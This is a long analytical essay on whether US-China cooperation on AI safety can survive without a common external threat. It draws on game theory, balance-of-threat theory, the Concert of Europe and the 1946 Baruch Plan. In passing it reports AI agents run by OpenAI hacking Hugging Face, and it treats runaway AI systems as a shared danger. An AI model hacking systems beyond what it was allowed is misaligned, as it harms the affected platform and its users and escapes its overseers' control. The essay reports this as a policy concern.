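# Whether US-China AI safety cooperation persists without a common external threat

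## What the question asks, and why rivals cooperate at all

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government wants its country to lead. In 2026 the two also began to cooperate on AI's dangers. They agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, to open a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. By the American account, they also agreed that humans stay involved in major military decisions. Rival great powers have cooperated before. The best-known precedent between these two is the opening President Richard Nixon made by visiting Beijing in 1972, when both governments feared the Soviet Union. No third state gives them a comparable reason to cooperate today, so it is an open question whether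 cooperation on AI safety can survive their next serious quarrel.

The columnist Thomas Friedman thinks that spreading disorder has replaced the Soviet Union as the common threat to the United States and China. In *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), published in The New York Times on 6 May, a week before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, he wrote that the summit could be the most significant between the two countries since Nixon met Mao Zedong. In his account, Nixon and Mao formed a tacit alliance against Moscow. He considers the most pressing part of today's disorder to be AI that can find and exploit software flaws, which would let terrorists, criminals or small states attack any society's infrastructure. Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft whom Friedman calls his tutor on the subject, told him that the new common threat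 "is not another country; it's a technology".

Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, predicted that AI would push the two countries into fierce competition and unusually deep cooperation at the same time, and that they would have no choice about it. The last claim goes too far, because each government may prefer to leave a shared danger to the other even when they would do well to address it together.

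The Nixon comparison drew at least two differing replies. Thomas Wright (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nixon Moment That Wasn’t*, rejected it because Nixon went to China to improve relations that would help Washington against Moscow, whereas Trump, as Wright sees it, went there to give up a policy of managed competition for a personal bond with Xi. Wright directed strategic planning at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, so he is defending a policy he helped to run, and his complaint covers trade and Taiwan as well as technology. But his point about Nixon holds regardless of the rest of his argument. A common enemy gives each partner a reason to welcome the other's strength, and nothing on Friedman's list of dangers gives Washington a reason to welcome a stronger China, or Beijing a reason to welcome a stronger United States.

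The Chinese commentator 海风 (2026) accepted the comparison and extended it in *中美共同的两个敌人* ("The two common enemies of China and the United States"). He or she agreed that AI out of control is one enemy and named "Taiwan independence" as the other, while conceding that the two governments take different positions on Taiwan. When the common enemy is a matter of interpretation, each side can propose its own, and hardly anyone in Washington would accept "Taiwan independence" as one.

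### Four kinds of threat

Friedman's "disorder" covers dangers that call for quite different kinds of cooperation: a hostile third state, a non-state group such as a terrorist cell or criminal gang, an AI system that escapes human control, and a war or accident between the United States and China.

Two rivals can cooperate against a third state by directing their existing strength at it. Neither has to limit itself, and if anything, each gains when the other arms, as long as the weapons are aimed at the third state.

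A non-state group is also outside both governments, but its weapon may come from a company in one of the two countries. Mundie argues in The New York Times that because American and Chinese companies were the first to build agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out long tasks by itself, the two countries must take the lead in controlling who gets them. Cooperation against the attackers then begins with each country's rules for its own companies.

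The danger of losing control of an AI system is even more domestic, because the developers most likely to build such a system work in the two countries that would be negotiating. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, a news report of September 2026, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on an episode in which AI agents run by the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. He held OpenAI's management responsible and added that AI laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". If he is right, each country can deal with the danger from its own systems, but a country that slows down loses ground in the AI race.

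The danger of war or accident between the two powers comes entirely from the powers themselves. In a speech on 10 November 2026, covered by The Straits Times, Bessent said that the AI dialogue should guard against shared risks and also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The conditions for a misunderstanding already exist. American intelligence agencies say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese state, has for years infiltrated the networks of American water, power and transport systems. Wright reports that when journalists asked Trump about it, he answered, "What they do, we do too".

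A common enemy is a third state that both powers fear and can help each other resist. A shared danger threatens both powers but comes from no hostile state, such as a disease, an accident, a criminal group or a runaway AI system. A common external threat is either a common enemy or a shared danger that arises outside both powers. The Soviet Union was a common enemy, and a gang with stolen AI tools is mostly an external danger. A runaway system from an American or Chinese laboratory is a shared danger but not an external one. A war between the two powers is not an external threat either, because it is a danger they pose to each other.

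In September 2026 the two governments had not settled which of these they meant to cooperate against, whereas Nixon and Mao already saw the Soviet Union as a common threat. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are", and he suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as candidates. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the talks, says that he also wanted a common view of shared goals and threats, and that the Chinese state news agency gave few details of the AI discussion.

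### Restraint without a signed promise

Rivals can restrain themselves without agreeing on an enemy, and even without talking. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished explicit bargaining from tacit bargaining, which *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes as bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible. Two rivals bargain tacitly when they cannot or will not negotiate openly, or when neither would trust the other's promises, and they reach mutual restraint through actions and signals.

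Each side then has to guess where the other will stop, knowing that the other is guessing too. Schelling's answer was the focal point, an outcome so conspicuous that each expects the other to expect it. He tried the idea on samples that were small and, by his own description, unscientific. When he asked people to meet a stranger in New York City with no agreed place or time, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. In another problem, two commanders had to send out troops on a map without communicating, and each wanted as much land as possible without a clash. Fourteen of the 22 players on one side drew their line along the river, and so did fourteen on the other side. The fifteen players who avoided the river drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them matched.

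The river need not be a fair boundary. A player it puts at a disadvantage often accepts it anyway, since no other line would occur to both players. The river also gives a retreating side somewhere to stop. Schelling gives the example of a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent. He can hold firm at 50, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. People expect each other to stop at a difference in kind much more readily than at a difference of degree, and whoever holds such a line can defend it by asking, "If not here, where?"

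A rule that a human must make certain military decisions has the same advantage as the river, because it draws a line between two kinds of decision. A cap on the computing power a developer may use to train an AI system is one number on a continuous scale, so either side can always argue for a slightly higher one. But rivals can also see troops on a river bank, whereas it is much harder to observe from abroad whether a human made a decision inside a command post or how a laboratory is training its newest system. If neither side can see the other's conduct, a tacit bargain over it gives them little to respond to.

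Reciprocal signals can partly replace promises between rivals. Schelling suggested that two parties who distrust each other can divide one large exchange into many small ones, so that each always has a next step to lose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for the economics prize the two men shared, notes that economists took more than forty years to develop the formal argument for this. Its example is the black hamlet, a fish that carries both sperm and eggs. Eggs take more resources to produce, so a fish that laid all its eggs at once might lose its partner. Instead, the fish lay a few at a time and take turns fertilising them. The Academy lists military disarmament among the human cases where the same logic may explain gradual progress.

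Mundie describes cyber conflict as a rougher kind of tacit bargain. He holds that the United States and China have long planted malicious code in each other's systems, that each knows the other could switch off its electricity, and that the two have in effect recreated the threat of mutual destruction that deterred nuclear war. Wright sees the same intrusions as one of the most aggressive parts of China's peacetime posture, and one that Trump freed of political consequences by shrugging it off. Which reading is right depends on whether both sides recognise a limit. If each holds the other's power grid hostage and neither touches it, that is restraint, but the calm would be little evidence of a government's intentions if it were preparing to strike first in a war over Taiwan. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case from the intrusions alone, and the two governments may not be able to either.

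### What happens to partners when the threat goes

Schelling focuses on how two parties coordinate, while the political scientist Stephen Walt starts with the danger around them. In Walt's balance-of-threat theory, states join forces against whichever state threatens them most. The level of threat depends on relative power, geographic closeness, offensive capability and perceived intentions, so a strong state with modest aims may cause less alarm than a weaker one that seems bent on conquest.

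If a threat brings partners together, a change in the threat should drive them apart. *Why alliances endure or collapse* (Walt, 1997) lists several ways this happens. The enemy may grow much weaker, or the partners may decide that it is less warlike than they had feared. They may also find the means to protect themselves alone. Or one partner may grow so strong that it no longer needs the others and begins to look like a threat to them. The same reasoning explains why wartime alliances usually break up after victory. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece, for example, turned on each other within days of defeating Turkey together in May 1913.

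Some alliances last after the threat that produced them is gone. Walt acknowledges that strong leaders can keep partners in an alliance by discouraging defection, and he expects an alliance with many institutions and personal contacts to have a more lasting effect on its members than a loose coalition does. These factors can delay the end of cooperation or create exceptions, but the main expectation is that cooperation fades with the threat.

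The theory gives two reasons for pessimism about cooperation between the United States and China in 2026. The Soviet Union, once their common threat, is gone, and on most of Walt's measures each country is now the leading candidate for the other's greatest threat. They should therefore be gathering allies against each other, as the United States largely did under Trump's first administration and then under Biden.

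Walt, however, defines an alliance as a commitment to mutual support against some outside actor, and he explicitly excludes agreements between adversaries to lower tension. His examples of such agreements are the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. Neither agreement was a response to a third state, so neither could lapse because a third state stopped being a threat. An AI incident channel is the same kind of agreement. Walt's predictions about allies facing a common enemy therefore do not automatically apply to rivals trying to avoid harming each other. The theory of repeated games is more useful for understanding such rivals.

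### The repeated game

Game theorists study the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, which for two AI powers would mean keeping an agreed restraint or breaking it, openly or in secret, for their own advantage. Four numbers describe what one player can get:

- T, the temptation, for defecting while the other cooperates
- R, the reward, when both cooperate
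- P, the punishment, when both defect
- S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other defects

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both cooperated.

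That is the result if they play once. If they expect to play repeatedly, each can respond to a defection by withholding cooperation later. Robert Aumann proved in 1959 that this threat can sustain cooperation when the game never ends. Later theorists extended such results to players who care less about the future than about the present, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round. A government with δ = 0.9 values a benefit one round away at nine-tenths of the same benefit now. Suppose both sides cooperate until one defects, the defection goes unanswered for k rounds, and the other side then defects for good. The number k is the detection lag.

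Permanent cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). A defector gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, and rearranging gives the condition

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other side responds after one round, δ must be at least 0.5. If it responds after four, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. Cooperation therefore requires much more patience from both governments when detection is slow. S does not appear in the condition because the condition concerns the defector's choice, but it still matters to the victim, who gets 0 instead of 3 in each round that the cheating goes unanswered.

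A common enemy increases what the two powers gain from working together, because each helps the other resist a state that both fear. If R rises from 3 to 4.5 as a result, the right-hand side falls to 0.5/4, or 0.125. The lowest δ that sustains cooperation is then 0.125 with a lag of one round and about 0.59 with a lag of four.

| Situation | Least δ, lag of one round | Least δ, lag of four rounds |
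|---|---|---|
| No common enemy (R = 3) | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Common enemy (R = 4.5) | 0.125 | 0.59 |
| Shared danger that makes mutual defection worse (R = 3, P = −5, S = −6) | 0.2 | 0.67 |

A common enemy makes cooperation easier, but cooperation does not require one. Take two governments with δ = 0.7. Without an enemy, they can cooperate if each detects cheating within one round, but not if detection takes two, since 0.7 squared is 0.49, just below the required 0.5. With an enemy, the threshold falls to 0.125 and they can tolerate a lag of five rounds. Because 0.125 is 0.5 cubed, for these payoffs the enemy triples the lag that cooperation can survive at any level of patience, before rounding to whole rounds. Two powers that lose their common enemy could in principle make up for the loss through verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps its word, if it let them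 catch cheating three times as fast.

In the same arithmetic, R falls back to 3 when the enemy disappears. Partners whose δ^k is between 0.125 and 0.5 were cooperating only because of the enemy, so they stop, as Walt expects. The exceptions are partners above 0.5, who keep cooperating.

A shared danger can also help without raising R, as the table's last row shows. If mutual defection ends in a disaster for both, P falls, and both sides have more to fear from punishment. (S falls too in the example, but only to keep the four payoffs in order.) If the danger strikes even a lone defector, say because a reckless laboratory loses control of its own system, T falls too, and if it falls below R, the temptation to defect disappears. These effects depend on what governments believe. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, the diplomat Thomas Greminger (2026), who heads the Geneva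 Centre for Security Policy, suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals to the negotiating table. On the payoffs above, however, the perception has to be strong enough to change what both governments think cheating is worth, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger will still be tempted to cheat.

Nobody can measure δ for a government, and the payoffs are invented, so the direction of each effect is more trustworthy than the numbers.

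### What the arithmetic leaves out

The condition assumes that each side sees correctly, even if late, what the other has done. But an innocent act can look like cheating. If each round carries a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the rule is permanent punishment, cooperation has only about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty rounds, even if neither side ever cheats. A more forgiving rule survives mistakes better but deters cheating less. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but two players who both follow it can take turns retaliating for a long time after a single mistake.

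Fear alone can undo cooperation between two sides that both want it. Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a numerical version in which each country gets 4 if both choose peace. A country that chooses war gets 3 against a peaceful neighbour and 2 against a warlike one, and a peaceful country that is attacked gets 0. A country that trusts its neighbour to stay peaceful has no reason to attack, but peace is the better choice only if it puts the chance of a peaceful neighbour above two-thirds. Punishment doesn't fix this kind of failure. Prompt and believable information may, which is the best argument for an incident channel between rivals who have no common enemy.

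Rivals may also care about the gap between them as much as about their own gains. Suppose each government subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. The temptation payoff stays at 5, since a successful defector leaves the other with nothing, but the payoff from mutual cooperation falls to 1.5 and the payoff from mutual defection to 0.5. The minimum δ needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.78 for a lag of one round, and reaches about 0.94 for a lag of four rounds. If each government subtracts all of the other's payoff, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth zero, and no degree of patience will sustain cooperation. A common enemy used to reduce this concern about relative gains, because part of what one side gained helped protect the other.

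The most serious omission for AI is a prize that ends the game. The threat of punishment works only if there is a later round in which to punish. Trump described the AI race as having no such round when he said, in words that Greminger quotes with alarm, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". Suppose that a defector has a chance w of gaining a permanent lead before the other side responds, and from then on gets T in every round. The condition becomes

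δ^k ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − w)(T − P)].

At w = 0.25 the right-hand side rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At w = 0.5 it reaches 1, and cooperation fails however patient the two governments are. With R = 4.5, that does not happen until w = 0.875. Cooperation without a common enemy is therefore far more vulnerable to the belief that AI offers a decisive win, even if that belief is false. A government that merely thinks its rival holds the belief has reason to expect cheating.

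Another complication from outside the game is the number of players. The Academy lists having many players as one of the things that make cooperation hard to sustain, and Friedman wants seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, to join the two governments in talks. Each government can keep its commitments only if its companies comply.

The other is linkage, which makes cooperation on one matter depend on a dispute over another. Schelling uses two simple games to show that a player can sometimes win one by threatening to spoil the other, which becomes practical once both are on the same agenda. A player who fears this threat should keep the agendas separate or give each to a different negotiator who is responsible only for that agenda. Washington and Beijing instead combined them in September 2026, when Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed trade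 and AI in the same talks. Infostart expected the summit that followed to cover Taiwan and the war in Iran as well. Linkage can strengthen an AI agreement because a side that cheats also risks losing a trade deal, but it can also cause the agreement to fail over a dispute unrelated to AI.

### What would count as persistence

Cooperation persists if the United States and China still keep, use or renew a commitment after the threat that prompted it has faded or after a dispute has broken out between them. An agreement that is still in force proves little, because it can stay in force long after both sides have stopped caring about it. Until the threat fades or a dispute breaks out, nobody knows whether the commitment would last, since both sides may be honouring it only because relations are good.

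Keeping, using and renewing an agreement leave different kinds of evidence. Showing that a government kept a promise of restraint requires some sign that it gave up something it would otherwise have done, because a state can easily honour a promise not to do what it never intended. Use of an incident channel is easier to recognise, because one government sends a warning at a tense moment and the other answers. Silence may mean that no incident occurred or that someone chose not to call. Renewal is most convincing when it takes political effort, as when leaders who did not make the agreement extend it during a dispute.

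US-China cooperation on AI safety is more likely to be tested by a dispute between the two countries than by the loss of a common threat. AI is still advancing, so the danger it poses is unlikely to fade soon, while Taiwan, trade and export controls on advanced chips could each produce a crisis with little warning.

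## Two wartime alliances after victory: Europe from 1815 and the Allies from 1945

A wartime alliance loses its common enemy on a known date, so we can see what the partners do without one. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia finally defeated Napoleon in 1815, and no two of them fought each other until Britain went to war with Russia in 1854. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union defeated Germany and Japan in 1945, but in March 1947 President Harry Truman asked Congress for money to contain Soviet influence. Both coalitions had planned to keep consulting after the war, so their intentions at victory do not explain the difference.

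### Europe after Napoleon

The four victors signed the Quadruple Alliance in Paris on 20 November 1815. They were leaving an army of occupation in France, and each promised up to 60,000 more men if the French attacked it. They also promised to use all their forces, if necessary, to keep Napoleon and his family from power. Against the more general danger of a new revolution in France, they promised only to consult each other and the French king about what to do.

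Article VI provided for meetings at fixed periods, and these became the congresses of the Concert of Europe. At Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the allies ended their occupation of France and admitted it to their consultations, but they also secretly renewed their alliance against it. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *From Balance to Concert* (1985) that victors bring a defeated power back into the system partly to keep restraining it. The allies' treatment of France fits that description well.

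Revolutions in Italy and Spain dominated the next three congresses, at Troppau in 1820, Laibach in 1821 and Verona in 1822. At Troppau, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to reverse revolutions by force, and an Austrian army put down the revolution in Naples in 1821. Britain sent only observers to Troppau and Laibach, and at Verona it refused to support a French invasion of Spain, which went ahead in 1823. George Canning, who became foreign secretary shortly before Verona, joked that conferences were useless when the powers agreed and dangerous when they did not. According to Jervis, Britain objected that a conference could coerce some of its members and make one country's ambitions look like the will of Europe.

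Britain's withdrawal ended the regular congresses, but the powers still called conferences when a crisis affected them all. They often negotiated jointly with Turkey, which put more pressure on the Turks and showed each power that the others were not making private deals. Their treaties also included promises of restraint. When Britain, France and Russia joined forces to make Turkey grant Greece independence, each promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or any trading advantage that other nations could not equally obtain. All five powers made a similar promise over Belgium.

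Negotiating jointly helped the powers detect defection sooner, and their promises of self-denial reduced what any of them could openly gain by acting alone. Neither practice required a common enemy. Jervis concedes that the powers repeated these promises so often that they may have become a ritual, but he thinks a government still could not break them lightly.

### Did revolution replace Napoleon?

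Fear of revolution partly replaced fear of Napoleon as a reason for the allies to cooperate. An uprising in one country could spread to the next, so each ruler had an interest in his rivals' survival. As late as 1854, the King of Prussia wrote that he would defend Austria against revolution out of "self-preservation", although he found Austria inconvenient and scheming.

Fear of revolution made rulers more careful with each other. A government that humiliated a rival risked setting off a revolt there that might cross the border. For the same reason, statesmen largely stopped inciting rebellion in unfriendly countries, which had been a common tactic. Even France had reason to be cautious. Its restored monarchy could overturn the peace settlement only by fighting a large war, and mobilising the country for one might have brought back the revolutionaries.

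But Britain and France felt less threatened by revolution than the other three powers, and many in Britain considered some revolutions a good thing. Once the congresses turned to putting revolutions down, the shared danger became the main cause of disagreement. It gave all five powers a reason to leave each other's regimes alone, which they mostly did, but it was not enough to produce a joint policy of intervention.

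Some historians doubt that the Concert restrained the powers much. W. N. Medlicott, whom Jervis quotes, wrote that "it was peace that maintained the Concert, and not the Concert that maintained peace". On this view, states that could not face another war would have avoided one with or without conferences. Jervis replies that a wish for peace is not enough, because states that all want security often frighten each other while pursuing it. Still, much in his own account supports the sceptics. The powers threatened war several times, and Britain was using France against its former allies soon after 1815. He also notes the historian Paul Schroeder's argument that Prince Metternich, the Austrian minister usually treated as a model statesman of the Concert, was not one.

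Korina Kagan went further in *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997). She examined how the powers acted in the crises over the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841 and concluded that they had largely pursued their own interests, as they would have without a concert.

Jervis dates the Concert from 1815 to 1854 but says it lasted in its strongest form only until 1822, and the other powers still feared France for most of those seven years. The powers cooperated much more weakly over the next three decades, and it is harder to tell how much of the peace was due to that cooperation.

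### From Yalta to the Truman Doctrine

When Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin met at Yalta in February 1945, Germany was still fighting and Roosevelt wanted Soviet help against Japan. The three leaders confirmed plans to occupy Germany in zones, promised free elections in the countries they were liberating, and agreed to give each permanent member of the future United Nations Security Council a veto. Germany surrendered in May, and Japan announced its surrender in August.

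Doubts about the partnership arose before the war ended. In a note written at the Potsdam conference that July, which the State Department later published, an American official wondered whether a country built on free speech could get on permanently with one ruled by secret police. The atomic bomb made the question urgent. In September, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* warned of a secret and "rather desperate" arms race. Stimson thought it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether it would be a willing partner by then.

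Disputes multiplied over the next months. In an early 1946 memorandum, which Teaching American History reproduces as *Letter to James Byrnes*, Truman told his Secretary of State that he would not recognise the governments of Romania and Bulgaria unless they changed radically, and that he wanted a strong protest over Soviet conduct in Iran. In February, Stalin declared that war was inevitable as long as capitalism survived, and the diplomat George Kennan sent his long telegram from Moscow, which argued for containment. By the end of March, the Soviet Union had missed a deadline on Iran, news of a Soviet spy ring had broken and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech.

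Few people in Truman's cabinet still argued for accommodation with Moscow. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace (1946) did so in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to Truman of 23 July. He described American policy as Moscow might see it, citing $13 billion for the armed services, continued production of atomic bombs, and a search for air bases across half the globe. He asked how Americans would feel if the Soviet Union had the bomb and they did not. Truman later asked him to resign. In March 1947, the president announced the Truman Doctrine, a policy of supporting "free peoples" against armed minorities or outside pressure.

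### The Baruch Plan

During this decline, the wartime allies tried to bring atomic weapons under international control. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in December 1945 to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up the following month.

The American proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. This would make cheating far easier to recognise, because any national plant doing such work would be illegal and inspectors would not have to judge whether it was producing for peace or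 for war. The line between legal and illegal plants was what Schelling would call a difference in kind, like the river on his map.

The consultants also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries in a strategic balance, so that no country would be left helpless if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States on the commission, presented a harsher version on 14 June 1946. The text of his speech, Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps the authority and its power to manage dangerous plants and to license and inspect the rest, but adds guaranteed punishment for violators and removes the veto in such cases. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but might need only twelve months, or less with secret preparation, if it seized one of the authority's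 plants. If the Security Council spent that time arguing, the violator would have its bomb. He wanted to shorten the detection lag, but even discovering cheating on the first day would do little good if the cheater could veto the response.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal that began with disarmament.

| | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
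|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Hand dangerous atomic work to an international authority | Stop making, keeping and using atomic weapons |
| Checks | The authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the others | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Punishment | Penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto | National laws, with the Council's veto intact |
| Existing bombs | Disposed of once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

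The two sides clashed most directly over the order of steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium and thorium, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal secret information while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the plan partway through after giving up very little. Gromyko's order would have favored the Soviet Union, because the United States would have destroyed its weapons before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The United States would, however, have kept the knowledge to build more.

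Dividing the bargain into smaller steps, as Schelling recommends, would not have solved this problem by itself. Small steps work when each side has something comparable to give at each stage. In 1946, the United States had bombs to give up, while the Soviet Union had secrets to disclose and could not take them back afterward.

Soviet policy on inspection shifted during 1946. At the end of July, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*, 1946). The American ambassador in Moscow had already dismissed the Soviet proposal as disingenuous and designed to obscure the issue (Smith, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, uses cables from Stalin's files to show that the change came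 that autumn. In October, a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

The commission voted on 30 December 1946. Ten members supported a report containing Baruch's principles, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Peter Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, his account for the New York Herald Tribune, called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement left. Gromyko even accepted that inspection bodies could take their everyday decisions by majority. But the vote only sent the report on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the Council never adopted the plan. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the December vote itself in the Security Council, which Kihss's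 report from the meeting contradicts.)

The veto was probably a poor reason to give up an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it strategically worthless to either side, because the only serious sanction against a nuclear power was the threat of war, and no Security Council vote could stop a government from making that threat. The commission's report recognised that a grave violation might give other states a right to self-defence, which does not require the Council's permission.

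Neither government seems to have wanted the agreement enough to settle the point. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had and continued the talks for propaganda. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, adds a military reason: with American troops going home and Soviet troops still in Europe, Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. In 1948, the Soviet delegation offered to bring the ban and the controls into force simultaneously, which removed a real dispute over the order of steps, but the two sides still did not reach an agreement.

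The American and Soviet governments both understood that an arms race could end in catastrophe. This shared danger led to a commission and a set of plans, but no further, and the bomb was also an advantage that the United States held and the Soviet Union was close to gaining. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

AI differs from the bomb in ways that make control harder. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead its development, that outsiders can verify nuclear activity more easily than AI development, and that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back, while AI has no obvious plateau. But the United States and China are better placed than the superpowers of 1946 in one respect, because both already have advanced AI systems and can offer each other similar concessions at the same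 time.

### Why one coalition lasted longer

Jervis attributes concerts to the wars that precede them. He finds only three in modern history, in 1815–54, 1919–20 and 1945–46, and each followed a war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest. Such a war leaves the victors afraid of another, and convinced that the defeated state is abnormally aggressive and will exploit any quarrel between them. A power that cheats its partners can therefore expect to gain less and lose more than usual.

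In the repeated game, if the victors' readiness to unite against a cheater reduces the temptation payoff T from 5 to 4, the minimum discount factor δ for a lag of one round falls from 0.5 to 0.33. T rises again as memories of the war fade. Each state also remembers its own sacrifices for unity better than its partners' sacrifices, and a generation that never saw the war takes over. Jervis thinks concerts decay in roughly this way.

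On his account, the Allies of 1945 lost the benefit of a common enemy much faster than the victors of 1815 because they divided Germany. France stayed whole and strong after 1815, so its neighbours had to keep watching it together. After 1945, each occupying power could control its own part of Germany. The British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, wrote in May 1946 that a divided Germany would mean losing "the one factor which might hold us and the Russians together".

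The number of great powers mattered too. After 1815, a state betrayed by one partner could expect help from several others, so it risked less by cooperating. In 1945, there were only two powers of the first rank, and no other state could do much to help either one if the other cheated. The Soviet Union, the weaker of the two, also had reason to fear the openness that close cooperation would have required.

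The concert of 1919 is a problem for this explanation. Germany remained whole after the First World War and there were several great powers, yet cooperation collapsed within about a year. Jervis attributes the collapse to the withdrawal of the United States and Russia for domestic reasons, which he admits lie outside his theory. That is plausible, but it leaves him with one lasting concert out of three and a special reason for one of the failures. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, objects that Jervis took his definition of a concert from the nineteenth-century case, and that if a concert can only follow a great war, nobody could build one to prevent such a war.

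Realists have a simpler account of why the alliance broke down after 1945. Once Germany and Japan had fallen, the United States and the Soviet Union were the only states strong enough to threaten each other, so balance-of-threat theory predicts that they would become rivals regardless of what they had promised at Yalta. This explains the speed of the break better than any single quarrel over Romania or Iran. It explains less well why the two superpowers later reached arms control agreements while each was still the other's main threat.

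G. John Ikenberry gives more weight to institutions. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that the winner of a major war can make its power more acceptable to others and its gains more lasting by binding itself to common rules. He sees a limited version of this in the 1815 settlement and a much fuller one among the Western democracies after 1945, which he thinks were better able to make such commitments believable.

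The two coalitions give Ikenberry's argument mixed support. The Allies of 1945 had a permanent organisation with a charter and a Security Council, far more than the occasional congresses of the 1815 coalition, but it did not hold Washington and Moscow together. Institutions helped hold the Western allies together, but those countries also had a new common enemy in the Soviet Union, so their first four decades of cooperation don't show how much each cause contributed. The survival of their military alliance, NATO, after the Soviet collapse is better evidence for him, though all its members were already allies.

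The United States and China have not recently won a war together, and they have no defeated enemy to watch and no group of equal powers to protect one if the other cheats. Most of what Jervis thinks sustained the Concert is therefore missing. The exception is early warning, which he considers useful even between adversaries. Before 1914, German planners valued surprise so highly that other governments did not know that German mobilisation meant war. Those governments therefore could not make timely threats that might have stopped it, and Germany learned too late how they would respond.

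## The United States and China against the Soviet Union, and after it

The United States and China have already lost one common enemy. Both feared the Soviet Union for about twenty years and worked together against it for most of that time. Moscow reconciled with Beijing in May 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. This case is a closer test than Europe after 1815 or the Allies after 1945 because the same two countries are now discussing AI. However, Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing less than three weeks after the reconciliation, and the United States responded with sanctions, so it is hard to tell whether the reconciliation or the crackdown damaged US-China cooperation.

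### How the alignment formed

China and the Soviet Union were allies in the 1950s, but in March 1969 their soldiers fought over Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River. They fought again that August on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, agreed that the United States had to make clear it would not support a Soviet attack on China. Kissinger worried that responding weakly when the Soviets sounded out the United States about an attack could make war more likely.

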